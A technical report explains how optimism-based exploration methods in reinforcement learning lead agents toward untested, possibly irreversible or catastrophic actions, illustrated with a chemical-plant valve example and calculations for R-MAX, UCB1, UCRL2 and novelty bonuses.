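# How optimism about the unknown draws exploring agents toward untested, possibly catastrophic actions

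## What it means for a learning agent to explore

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. The program receives a numerical score after each action and adjusts its behavior to collect a higher total. Its programmers set up the scoring but do not show it correct behavior. Researchers have trained game-playing programs, robot controllers and, more recently, language models this way.

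A learning agent explores by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. It has to do this because it often has no other way to find out whether they are better than what it already does. Many methods encourage exploration by valuing an untried action more highly than the evidence warrants, some by design and some through errors in their estimates. In a video game, the agent loses a few rounds as a result. But the inflated value also draws an agent toward untried actions that might destroy equipment or kill someone. Designers have to decide whether an agent in such a setting should treat the unknown as promising or as dangerous.

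### States, actions and values

The learning program is the agent, and everything it acts on is the environment. At each time step, the agent observes the environment's current condition (the state) and picks an action. It then receives a number, the reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. Control engineers call the agent the controller and the environment the plant (Murphy, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

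An action can bring reward or do damage long after the agent takes it, so the agent tries to maximize its total reward over future steps. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Discounting keeps an endless sum finite and favors agents that reach their goals quickly. A γ of 0.99 can also be read as a 1 percent chance at every step that the interaction ends, which gives the agent a planning horizon of around 100 steps.

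The action value, or Q-value, is the discounted total reward an agent expects if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts well afterwards.

Q(s, a) = the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the action itself, and r₁, r₂, … are the rewards that follow. An action can bring a good reward now but have a low value because it ruins later rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists confusing reward with value first among its practical pitfalls. Agents that use action values usually take the available action with the highest estimated value.

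### The valve example

Suppose a controller runs a chemical plant by choosing the setting of one valve. At each step it receives a reward between 0 and 1 that measures the plant's output, and the discount factor is 0.99. The highest value any setting can have is that of earning the full reward of 1 forever, which is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

The controller has tried setting A 100 times, with an average reward of 0.6 per step, so keeping the valve at A is worth about 60. It has never tried setting C. Either C runs the plant better, earns 0.9 per step and is worth 90, or it wrecks the plant, stops output for good and is worth 0. If the wreck also injures people or poisons a river, C's true value is below 0. A reward with a minimum of 0 cannot represent this, so the designers would have to extend the scale below 0 to count the damage.

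A controller exploits when it stays with A, the best setting on the evidence so far, and explores when it tries C. Exploring matters because, if C is the better setting, a controller that never tries it loses 0.3 at every step, or 30 in discounted value, and more experience with A will not reveal the loss.

An exploring agent faces two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose each step produces a batch that either succeeds, for a reward of 1, or fails, for a reward of 0, and that 60 of the 100 batches at setting A succeeded. The outcome of the next batch is random, so nobody can predict it, however long the plant has run. The agent is also uncertain about A's long-run success rate, but that uncertainty shrinks as data arrive. The estimate of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.05 after 100 trials and would have one of about 0.005 after 10,000. This second kind, which comes from a lack of data, is called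 epistemic uncertainty. In the simplest case that Murphy works through, the agent holds a probability distribution over the unknown success rate of each action and updates it by counting successes and failures. The distribution grows narrow for an action the agent has tried many times and stays unchanged for one it has never tried.

The uncertainty about C is epistemic, because this valve in this plant either tolerates the setting or does not. A single trial would remove most of the doubt, but it might also destroy the plant.

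Researchers usually score a learning agent by its regret, the reward it loses compared with following the best policy from the start. In the valve example, a controller that always stays with A has a discounted regret of 30 if C is good and none if C is ruinous. A controller that tries C at the first step has no regret if C is good and a regret of 60 if C is ruinous, not counting the damage outside the plant.

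The starting point of the comparison matters a great deal. A more lenient standard requires only that the agent eventually do as well as anyone could from its present position. The controller of a wrecked plant meets this standard, because every setting now yields 0. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) dryly describes an agent in such a position as "(finally) acting optimally".

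### Worlds that reset and worlds that do not

How reckless it is to try C depends on whether the plant can be restarted after a wreck. A real plant can't be, but in a simulator the programmer restarts it, and the controller has lost one run and learned something useful. Much of reinforcement learning works this way, with training divided into episodes that are each followed by a fresh start.

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that agents can recover from their mistakes. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, observes that most known guarantees on regret either divide time into episodes or assume that the agent can recover from anything in the environment. Neither assumption suits a spaceship or a surgical operation, at least when a simulation misses details of the physical world that matter. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under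 Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, criticize learning theory in general for the same reason, and add that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards.

If an agent has at least a fixed chance ε of irreversible failure at every step, its chance of surviving *t* steps is at most (1 − ε)^*t*. With ε at one in a thousand, that limit is 37 percent after 1,000 steps and less than one in 20,000 after 10,000. The agent has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the risk per step falls toward zero fast enough that the risks of all future steps have a finite sum. Exploration at a rate that never falls toward zero does not meet that condition if some of the untested actions are fatal.

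*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) measured the effect in simulated robots. In one task, a robot arm moves objects around a table and cannot retrieve any that fall off the edge. As the experimenters moved the targets closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended permanently stuck rose from 0.10 to 0.95 for learners without resets, but stayed at zero for learners with resets.

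That contrast is partly built in, since a restart undoes any fall. The control condition is stronger evidence. Shaik and Venkataraman put a shelf just below the table edge, within the arm's reach, and changed nothing else. Objects went over the edge as often as before, but the arm never ended a run stuck. The task was just as difficult, so the difference must come from whether a fall could be reversed.

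In a navigation task from the same benchmark, one region traps slow-moving agents. An agent that planned with a learned model of its surroundings eventually found a fast, safe route straight across the region and was never stuck again, but it had been trapped there repeatedly while exploring. If the first capture had been fatal, the agent would not have survived to use that route.

### Catastrophes and traps

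The literature uses "catastrophe" and "trap" loosely. In this report, a catastrophe is an outcome whose loss far exceeds anything the agent could gain by exploring, and a trap is a set of states that the agent cannot leave once it has entered.

An agent can fall into a trap without causing a catastrophe, or the reverse. A crash in a racing game is bad but is neither, because the agent can start another race with nothing lost. A cleaning robot that permanently locks itself in the only room it has to clean is in a trap, but it may do its job just as well there. A controller that blacks out a city for a week has caused a catastrophe, and the loss may exceed anything it could have saved on fuel, but it is not in a trap because the power comes back on. The worst case is both at once, such as a wrecked plant with damage beyond the site.

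Some authors define these terms differently. Plaut and colleagues reserve "catastrophe" for errors that nobody can repair, which excludes the blackout. Kosoy defines a trap as a state in which the agent's regret keeps growing in proportion to time, however well it acts, so the harmless locked room is not a trap. Cohen and colleagues use the broader sense adopted here, and point out that much of the field avoids the subject by assuming an ergodic environment, one in which an agent can get from any state to any other.

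Catastrophe is much worse than falling short of the best possible result, though measures such as regret put both on one scale. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose two reference points to separate them. The first is the value people would get if they deployed no agent, and anything below it counts as harm. Harm is not always catastrophic, as when a robot knocks over a vase, so a second reference point is needed. This is the value of a world whose course has nothing to do with human preferences, as if the work people had put into it were gone. The further an outcome falls from the first point toward the second, the more catastrophic it is.

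Suppose that without a learning controller, the plant would have stayed at setting A, for a value of 60. If C had turned out to yield 0.5 per step, for a value of 50, switching to C and staying there would have been a harmful mistake of the same kind as the vase. Wrecking the plant would undo what its builders achieved.

### Why a worse disaster does not change an optimistic choice

An optimistic agent values an uncertain action at or near the best value consistent with the evidence. For setting C, that value is 90 if the controller has narrowed the possibilities to the two described above, or 100 if it knows only that rewards cannot exceed 1. Both values exceed 60, so the controller opens the valve to C.

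An optimistic score for C depends only on how good C might be and ignores the value of the wreck, so making the possible disaster worse changes neither the score nor the choice. An agent that weighed both outcomes by their probabilities would behave differently. The table shows what happens as the designers count more of the outside damage.

| Value of a wreck | Optimistic score for C | Expected value of C if it is 90% likely to be good | Chance of being good that C needs to match A |
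|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 81 | 67% |
| −1,000 | 90 | −19 | 97.2% |
| −10,000 | 90 | −919 | 99.7% |

In the first row the optimist and the averager agree, and exploring is sensible. When lost production is the only cost, the wreck loses 60 against a possible gain of 30, and a controller that is 90 percent sure of C should try it. The two part company in the second row, where the wreck has become a catastrophe in the sense defined above. (A pessimistic agent, which scores C by its worst case, would refuse it in all three rows.)

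An optimistic agent lowers an action's score only when evidence rules out the good outcome. As long as that outcome remains possible, the score stays the same, even if the agent learns that the bad outcome is more likely or more harmful than anyone thought.

### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), the best-known warning about the dangers of exploration, lists safe exploration among five research problems concerning accidents in machine learning. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but not with putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

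"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argues that exploration is dangerous because it means taking actions whose consequences the agent does not understand well. In an Atari game, the harm is limited to a lost life or some lost points. Outside the game, as with robot helicopters or industrial control systems, a bad action may destroy the agent or leave it in a state it cannot get out of. The paper notes that two common exploration rules make no attempt to avoid these dangers. Epsilon-greedy picks an action at random a small share of the time, and R-max treats unexplored actions optimistically.

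They also suggested that more sophisticated methods, which follow one exploratory plan over many steps, could do more harm than these, since "a coherently chosen bad policy may be more insidious than mere random actions". They argued this without testing it, and whether it holds depends on how many wrong actions it takes to cause a catastrophe. Where a single action is fatal, random exploration offers little protection. A valve controller that picks at random between A and C on one step in a hundred has less than a 1 percent chance of avoiding C for 1,000 steps. But if the wreck required ten particular wrong moves in a row, random exploration would almost never complete the sequence, while an agent committed to an exploratory plan could complete it on the first attempt.

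Amodei and colleagues noted that engineers often deal with the problem by hand. They program the helicopter to override its learned policy and climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. Likewise, an engineer who knew that C was ruinous would lock the valve out of that position. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid.

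They saw some hope of solving the problem, because people can often tell which actions are dangerous without trying them. Someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and it takes very little prior knowledge to see which is safer. Similarly, the valve's drawings might show whether C is safe. An exploration rule based only on how often the controller has tried each setting makes no use of the drawings.

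## Optimistic starting values and upper confidence bounds

A designer can make an agent explore without programming any exploratory moves, by inflating the scores of actions the agent knows little about and having it always take the action with the highest score. The agent can repeat an action that turns out to be good, while the score of a bad one falls and the agent moves on. In *Exploration Driven by an Optimistic Bellman Equation*, Tosatto, D'Eramo and colleagues divide these methods into those that start every action value high and those that compute a confidence interval for each value.

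### High starting values

In Q-learning, a standard method for learning action values, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action and corrects it after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves toward the new evidence.

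The estimates need starting values, and a poor choice can stop exploration. Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, give an example with one state and two actions, with rewards of 0.1 and 1. If both estimates start at 0, an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate first picks one at random. That action's estimate then rises above 0, so the agent repeats it forever. Half the time, the repeated action is the one with the reward of 0.1.

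If both estimates start at the highest possible value, which is 1/(1 − γ) when rewards cannot exceed 1, the agent ends up with the better action whichever it tries first. The estimate for the action with reward 0.1 falls as soon as the agent tries it, and the agent switches to the other. The action with reward 1 is worth its starting value, so its estimate does not fall. The update rule also gives high estimates to actions that lead to a state with an untested action, because that state's maximum estimate is high. The agent will therefore travel some distance to try something new.

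The designer has to know the scale of the rewards to set these values, as *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning* (Machado, Srinivasan and Bowling, 2014) points out. In the valve example, a starting value of 50 for setting C would leave C untested forever, because A is worth 60. A starting value of 1,000 would get C tested, but *The many faces of optimism* (2008) warns that estimates set too high take a long time to correct.

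Even a starting value of 0 can be optimistic. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) compares two ways of scoring the same task, with every estimate starting at 0. The data the agent needs grow polynomially with the length of the task when the scoring puts 0 at or above the actions' true values, but exponentially when it makes 0 pessimistic. An agent whose rewards are all penalties, such as a robot that loses points for every collision, therefore starts out optimistic if its estimates start at 0, whether or not its designers intended it.

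### R-MAX

Textbooks long treated optimistic starting values as a useful trick with no theory behind it. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) formally justified the trick in *R-max*, using an agent that learns a model of its environment and plans with it.

The R-MAX agent begins with every state-action pair marked "unknown". In its model, an unknown pair always leads to a fictitious state that gives the maximum reward, R_max, at every step from then on. The agent works out the best policy in this model, follows it, and records where each action actually leads. Once it has tried a pair m times, it replaces the fictitious transition with the observed transition frequencies, marks the pair "known", and plans again.

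The proof compares the model with the world. Suppose for simplicity that the model is exactly right about the known pairs. It never understates a reward, so the agent's policy earns at least as much in the model as the best policy earns in reality. The model and the world differ only on paths that reach an unknown pair, where the average reward per step differs by at most R_max. So if the agent actually earns d less per step than the best policy, it must have at least a d/R_max chance of reaching an unknown pair within its planning horizon. The agent is therefore always either doing nearly as well as possible or likely to learn something soon. It can't keep learning forever, because N states and k actions allow at most N × k × m visits to unknown pairs.

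Brafman and Tennenholtz called this property "implicit explore or exploit" because the agent never chooses between exploring and exploiting. It follows its best plan and learns afterwards whether the high value was real.

The argument bounds how many times the agent visits unknown pairs, regardless of what happens during those visits. In the valve plant, R-MAX records C's reward of 0 at the first wreck but keeps the fictitious state as C's destination until the m-th wreck. With the example's discount factor of 0.99, C's score drops from 100 to 0 + 0.99 × 100 = 99. The controller tries C again as soon as someone has rebuilt the plant, and continues this way until it has caused m wrecks.

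For a plant with two states (running and wrecked), a planning horizon of 100 steps and a tolerated error of 0.1, the formula in Brafman and Tennenholtz's proof gives an m of more than 500 billion visits per pair. That is a worst-case figure, and anyone using the method has to pick a much smaller m by hand. Rao and Whiteson proposed a milder rule, V-MAX, which uses the evidence from the start. After n of the m visits, it treats only the remaining m − n as if they would bring the maximum. With m = 5, C's score falls to 80 after one wreck, 60 after two and 40 after three.

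### Upper confidence bounds

An upper confidence bound is the highest value that an action could plausibly have, given the results so far. The agent computes one for each action and takes the action with the highest. Hoeffding's inequality gives such a bound for rewards between 0 and 1. After n trials with average reward x̄, the true average is below

x̄ + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

except with probability δ at most, and subtracting the same term gives a lower bound. For a one-sided confidence of 99 percent, δ is 0.01. After 100 trials the added term is √(4.605/200), or about 0.15, which puts setting A between 0.45 and 0.75 per step and its discounted value between 45 and 75. Setting C has no trials, so its reward lies anywhere between 0 and 1 and its value anywhere between 0 and 100. An optimist compares 75 with 100 and opens the valve to C.

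More experience with A strengthens the case for C. After 10,000 trials, A's upper bound has fallen to about 0.615, while C's is still 1. By this measure, a controller that has run safely for years at one setting has less reason to stay there than it had at the start.

The best-known rule of this kind is UCB1, from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options with unknown average rewards, like a row of slot machines. UCB1 tries every option once and afterwards picks the one with the highest value of

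x̄ⱼ + √(2 ln n / nⱼ)

where n is the number of plays so far and nⱼ is the number of those that went to option j.

UCB1 picks an inferior option only if the best option's observed average is misleadingly low, the inferior option's is misleadingly high, or the gap Δ between their true averages is smaller than twice the inferior option's added term. The first two each have a probability of at most 1/n⁴ for any given pair of trial counts. The added term shrinks with every trial of the inferior option, so the third condition becomes impossible after 8 ln n / Δ² of those trials. Auer and colleagues conclude that the expected number of trials of an inferior option is at most 8 ln n / Δ² plus a small constant. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis*, shows that the proofs for several later variants have the same structure: the estimates stay close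 to the truth with high probability, and the rest follows from two short lemmas that don't involve probability.

The logarithm in the formula keeps growing slowly while an option goes untried, so an agent using UCB1 never permanently stops trying any option. This keeps the agent from abandoning a good option after early bad luck, but it also makes the agent keep returning to bad ones.

### Planning in the best plausible model

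*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) extended confidence bounds from single choices to whole environments. Its algorithm, UCRL2, estimates the average reward of every state-action pair and the probability of each next state, and puts a confidence region around each estimate. Among the models of the environment that fit inside all these regions, the agent looks for the one in which the best policy earns the most reward. It follows that policy until it has doubled the number of times it has tried some state-action pair, then recomputes the regions and chooses again.

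With high probability the true environment is among the plausible models, so the chosen model promises at least as much as the best policy can really earn. If the agent earns less, the results contradict the model and the regions tighten. Jaksch and colleagues proved that the total regret after T steps is at most

34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. D, the diameter, is the average number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to another by the quickest policy, for the two states that are hardest to connect. Regret that grows with the square root of time means that the average loss per step shrinks toward zero.

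The harm from an accident affects this bound through both D and the range of rewards. If rebuilding the wrecked plant takes 1,000 steps, D is at least 1,000, and if nobody can rebuild it, D is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. The formula is for rewards between 0 and 1, and the bound grows in proportion to their range. If the designers score a wreck at −10,000 to count the damage outside the plant, the permitted regret becomes 10,001 times as large.

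UCRL2 is optimistic about where actions lead as well as about their rewards, and this causes it to fail when its list of states includes some that the agent cannot reach. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018) consider this problem in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*. In the video game Breakout, for example, a picture of a wall with a single hole in its middle is valid, but the agent cannot produce it by playing from a full wall. UCRL2 assumes that such a state has the maximum reward and that every action has the highest probability of leading there that the data allow. The agent therefore keeps trying to reach it, and its regret grows in proportion to time.

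Fruit and colleagues' remedy is to rule out a transition to a never-visited state once the agent has tried the action often enough without seeing that transition. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, the threshold after a million steps is about 16 tries. This stops the agent from pursuing states it can't reach, but it doesn't change how the agent treats an action like C, which it has never tried.

### How many wrecks it takes

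Now suppose that the plant resets after every wreck, as it would in a simulator. The controller uses Q-learning with a step size of 0.1, C starts at 100, A stays at 60, and a wreck ends the episode with a value of 0. Each wreck cuts C's score by a tenth, from 100 to 90, 81, 72.9, 65.6 and finally 59.0, so the controller starts to choose A only after the fifth wreck.

In a plant that doesn't reset, the controller would make only the first of these five choices. Even if it somehow survived, it would choose C again, because C would still score 90.

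The table shows the same calculation for other rules. In each case, the controller has already tried A 100 times with an average of 0.6, and every time it picks C there is a wreck.

| Rule | Wrecks |
|---|---|
| Starting value 100, step size 0.1 | 5 |
| Starting value 100, step size 0.01 | 51 |
| Starting value 1,000, step size 0.1 | 27 |
| R-MAX with m = 5 | 5 |
| V-MAX with m = 5 | 3 |
| Hoeffding bound, fixed at 99% | 5 |
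| UCB1 | 12 in a row, about 45 by step 10,000 |
| Random choice on 10% of steps | about 500 by step 10,000 |

UCB1 does worse than the fixed 99 percent bound because its confidence level rises over time. After one wreck, C's score is 3.0 and A's is 0.9, so C's score has to fall a long way before the controller returns to A. Still, 45 wrecks is well within Auer and colleagues' bound, which allows 209 for a gap of 0.6 over 10,000 steps. A theorist would call this efficient learning, which is a fair description when the wrecks happen only in a simulator.

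Scoring a wreck more harshly helps only after the first one has happened, because the penalty doesn't enter the estimate until then. If the designers count a wreck as −1,000, a single one lowers the estimate for C from 100 to −10 under the rule in the first row, and the controller never tries C again.

These numbers are for one state. A real plant runs at many temperatures and feed rates, and a controller that stores a separate value for each combination has to learn about C in each one. With 1,000 such states and 5 wrecks in each, it needs 5,000 wrecks to learn to avoid C in all of them. With the harsher penalty it needs one wreck per state, or 1,000 in total.

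### Compared with random exploration

The usual alternative, epsilon-greedy, makes a fixed share of moves at random. When a danger is one action away, this is worse than optimism, as the last row of the table shows, because the agent keeps picking C at the same rate however much it has learned. Auer and colleagues note that a constant exploration rate makes regret grow in proportion to time. The common fix is to lower the rate in proportion to 1/n. In their simulations of choices among 2 or 10 options, a well-tuned version of that rule almost always did best, but its performance dropped quickly when it was poorly tuned.

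The comparison reverses when the danger is many steps away. Suppose an agent has 4 actions and a 10 percent exploration rate, and a disaster requires 10 specific actions in a row, none of which the agent's current policy would choose. The chance of picking the required action at any step is 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.025, and the chance of doing so ten times in a row is 0.025¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁶. At one attempt per second, the agent would need about 300 million years to reach the disaster.

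An optimistic planner can go there on its first attempt. Suppose the agent knows the way but has never tried the last action, so it values that action at 100. Discounting by 0.99 per step over ten steps reduces this to about 90, which is still more than the 60 it can get where it is, even if the ten steps give no reward. By the same arithmetic, it would walk up to 50 steps without reward to try one untested action. Amodei and colleagues suspected that coherent exploration could be more dangerous than random moves, and they were right about disasters of this kind.

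Researchers usually present the same fact as an advantage of optimism. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the amount of experience Q-learning needs is inversely proportional to the chance of visiting the hardest-to-reach state, so an agent that seeks out rare states learns accurate values sooner. Designers want this behavior if that state holds a prize, but the agent can't tell beforehand whether it holds a prize or a disaster.

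The figure of 10⁻¹⁶, though, applies only if all ten actions go against the agent's policy, so it is not a general safety margin for random exploration. If the agent's policy would already lead it to take seven of them, because the dangerous route mostly follows the ordinary one, the chance per attempt rises to about 1 in 110,000. A simulated agent can make that many attempts in an afternoon.

The figure also assumes that a single ordinary action forces the agent to restart the sequence, but in some accidents the steps accumulate. If the disaster happens once ten safety valves have been opened in a certain order, and the controller never closes any of them, each valve takes 40 steps on average and the whole sequence takes about 400. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (2018) identifies structural properties of environments in which random exploration is enough to learn well in a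 reasonable number of steps. There is no reason to expect random exploration in such environments to find bad outcomes more slowly than good ones.

### Whether similar states could teach the danger

One objection to the count of 5,000 wrecks is that practical agents rarely keep a separate entry for every state. They estimate values from features of the state or with a neural network, so what they learn in one state carries over to others. A sensible agent that had seen C wreck the plant at 300 degrees would not need to see it happen again at 301.

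The objection is right about the repeated wrecks. If the controller stores one value for C and uses it in all 1,000 states, 5 wrecks are enough for all of them. But sharing the value doesn't prevent the first wreck. To avoid that one, the controller needs bad results from something that resembles C but is not itself disastrous.

Sometimes such results exist. Suppose A opens the valve to 40 percent and C to 80 percent, and the controller has also tried 70 percent, where it earned only 0.1 per step. If the engineers know that the reward changes by at most 0.02 for each percentage point, C can earn at most 0.1 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.3. This is below A's 0.6, so even an optimistic controller rejects C without trying it. Theory supports the general idea. *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, an annotated list of results, credits Kakade, Kearns and Langford (2003) with showing that an agent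 can explore even infinitely many states if it has a measure of the distance between them.

The rejection depends on performance getting worse on the way to the disaster. Many machines instead perform better as they approach failure. A boiler, for example, delivers more steam as the pressure rises, until it bursts. If the controller had earned 0.8 at 70 percent, generalization would have made C look better than before, and the engineers' limit of 0.02 per point would have been false near the disaster.

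An optimistic agent is also bad at looking for warnings. In *The End of Optimism?*, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016) proved that no algorithm based on optimism achieves the lowest possible long-run regret in linear bandits. In these problems, the reward of every option depends on the same few unknown weights, so trying one option gives information about the others. Optimistic algorithms fall short because the most informative option may be one the agent already knows is inferior, and an optimistic agent has no reason to choose it.

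Suppose the valve had a low-pressure test setting that earned only 0.2 per step but showed whether the seals would hold at C. One test would reduce output by 0.4 and could save the plant. But the seals hold in the best model consistent with the data, so an agent that plans with that model expects no benefit from the test and goes directly to C.

Neural networks generalize too, but less predictably. Rashid and colleagues initialized ten small networks to output the same high value everywhere, then trained them on a handful of points. Away from those points, the networks' outputs ended up very different, and some were no longer high. An agent built on such a network might lose its optimism about C after unrelated experience and never try it. It would have avoided C by luck, since the training included nothing about C's danger, and a different starting network might have made C more attractive.

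Rashid and colleagues regarded this loss of optimism as a defect and repaired it. Their method adds to every learned value a term that depends only on how often the agent has taken the action in that state:

Q⁺(s, a) = Q(s, a) + C/(N(s, a) + 1)^M

N is the number of visits, M sets how fast the optimism fades, and the constant C (unrelated to valve setting C) can be as high as 1/(1 − γ). With this repair, untested actions keep their high scores whatever the network has learned elsewhere, and the agents explored better in hard games. But the repair also removes the protection that generalization might have given. Suppose the valve controller has wrecked the plant in 999 states, and its network correctly predicts that setting C is worth 0 in the last one. If the controller counts visits separately for each state, N is still 0 there and the added term is 100, so the controller scores setting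 C at 100 and opens the valve.

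## Bonuses for novelty

Count-based rules such as R-MAX need a separate record for every state. An agent that sees the world through a camera almost never gets exactly the same picture twice, so nearly every state has a count of zero and looks equally new. Novelty bonuses extend optimism to such settings by adding to the reward whenever the agent reaches something unfamiliar. The agent learns its action values from the total, so an action that leads toward unfamiliar states gets a high value even if the bonuses are many steps away.

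### Counts and pseudo-counts

If there are few enough states to count, the bonus can shrink with the number of visits n. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) mentions 1/n and 1/√n as choices used in earlier work. The 1/√n bonus shrinks at the same rate as the added term in an upper confidence bound with a fixed confidence level. For larger problems, *#Exploration* (2016) sorts states into groups with a hash function and counts the visits to each group. Its bonus is β/√n, where n is now the number of visits to the group and β sets the size of the bonus.

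Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with an estimate, the pseudo-count. The agent trains a model that gives every game screen a probability, based on the screens so far. Call the probability of a screen ρ just before the model trains on it and ρ′ just after. If the model were simply counting, ρ would be N/n and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1), where N is the number of earlier visits to that screen and n is the total number of screens so far. Solving for N gives

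N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If seeing a screen once more raises the probability the model assigns to it from 2 percent to 3 percent, the screen's pseudo-count is about 2. If the probability rises only to 2.01 percent, the model has little left to learn about the screen, and the pseudo-count is about 196.

With a bonus for novelty, an agent explored 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, with deadly obstacles in between. Earlier learning agents had struggled to get out of the first room.

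A screen the agent has never seen can still have a positive pseudo-count if it resembles familiar ones. In the valve plant, the instrument readings just after a switch to setting C might be nearly the same as those at A, which would make the bonus for C small. The controller would then be less likely to try C, but only because the readings are similar, which is not evidence that C is safe.

### Prediction error and the noisy TV

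Another family of bonuses is based on prediction error. The agent trains a network to predict the next observation from the current one and the chosen action, and its bonus is the size of the error. The error shrinks as the network trains on similar situations, so familiar situations earn smaller bonuses.

Bonuses for prediction errors do not shrink where the outcome is random. The standard illustration is a television showing static. Nobody can predict the next picture, so an agent that earns such a bonus can watch it forever. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested this with an agent that had to find a goal in a maze of nine rooms. With a prediction-error bonus, the agent typically learned to reach the goal every time. When they added a TV and an action that changed the channel, learning slowed drastically, although some runs still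 succeeded in the end.

Prediction error is useful as a bonus only when it comes from a lack of data (epistemic uncertainty). It can also come from randomness, from a model that is too simple or lacks necessary information, or from training that fails to find the best predictor.

In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) measured how much the confusion harms an agent's predictions. Half the cells of their grid world always showed the same picture, and the other half showed a new random picture at every visit. After 35,000 steps, they tested how well each agent could predict the learnable half. The average error was 2.35 for an agent that moved at random and 7.11 for one with a prediction-error bonus, which had spent nearly all its time among the random pictures. Their own method trains a second network to estimate the error that will remain after learning, and subtracts that estimate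 from the bonus. This reduced the average error to 1.86.

Other methods also remove the attraction of noise. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) rewards the agent for improving its predictions. *Model-Based Active Exploration* (Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez, 2019) trains several models on different parts of the agent's experience and rewards actions whose outcomes the models predict differently. The models all make similarly uncertain predictions about static, so watching it earns little reward.

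None of these repairs makes an agent less interested in setting C. The uncertainty about C is epistemic, and that is the kind they preserve. They may even increase the danger, because an agent that wastes its time on a noisy gauge is at least not opening the valve. (Shyam and colleagues say that their method copes with "risk", but they mean randomness, not harm.)

Their method also reaches new places sooner. With an ordinary bonus, the agent has to find something new by chance before it can learn to return to it. Shyam and colleagues' agent works out in advance where its models disagree and plans a route there. In a chain of 50 states, it tried every transition within about 15 episodes, while two optimistic methods had tried only 40 percent of them after 60 episodes. A controller that explores this way has no data on C, so its models may well disagree about C more than about anything else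 in the plant.

A novelty bonus can also lead an agent away from information about danger. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) describe a machine with an alarm that may or may not ring one day. At startup, the agent must choose permanently between playing with a display of random digits and colors and inspecting the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display off. They prove that under a pseudo-count bonus, every optimal policy skips the inspection if the bonuses are added up over 64 steps or more. The display keeps producing varied observations, while the inspection gives one informative answer and then a blank screen. A low-pressure test of the valve's seals would be at the same disadvantage.

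### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues' random network distillation (RND) avoids the randomness by giving the agent a prediction problem with a fixed answer. A target neural network, whose random weights never change, turns each game screen into a list of numbers. A second network, the predictor, learns to output the same numbers by training on the screens the agent has visited. The bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs. The predictor matches the target well only on screens like those it has trained on, so unfamiliar screens tend to produce a larger bonus.

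They first tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of one other digit, and measured its error on new images of that digit. The error fell as the number of examples rose, as a novelty bonus should.

They then trained agents on six Atari games with sparse rewards. Most of the experiments used 128 copies of a game at once and nearly two billion frames of play. In Montezuma's Revenge, the RND agent scored 8,152 on average, against 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. Their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. An agent with an ordinary prediction-error bonus scored only 400. The game sometimes repeated an agent's previous action instead of carrying out the one it had just chosen, so an agent standing in a doorway could not predict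 which room it would be in next. The agent with the prediction-error bonus moved back and forth between two rooms because this unpredictability kept earning it a bonus, as a noisy TV would.

RND has the same weakness when the observations are random, because each image of static is new. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid world, RND had an error of 2.22 when it received the agent's position and 6.84 when it received the images. The bonus can also disappear where it should be largest, because the predictor sometimes matches the target on inputs unlike anything it has trained on (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*). A low RND score is therefore weak evidence that a situation is familiar.

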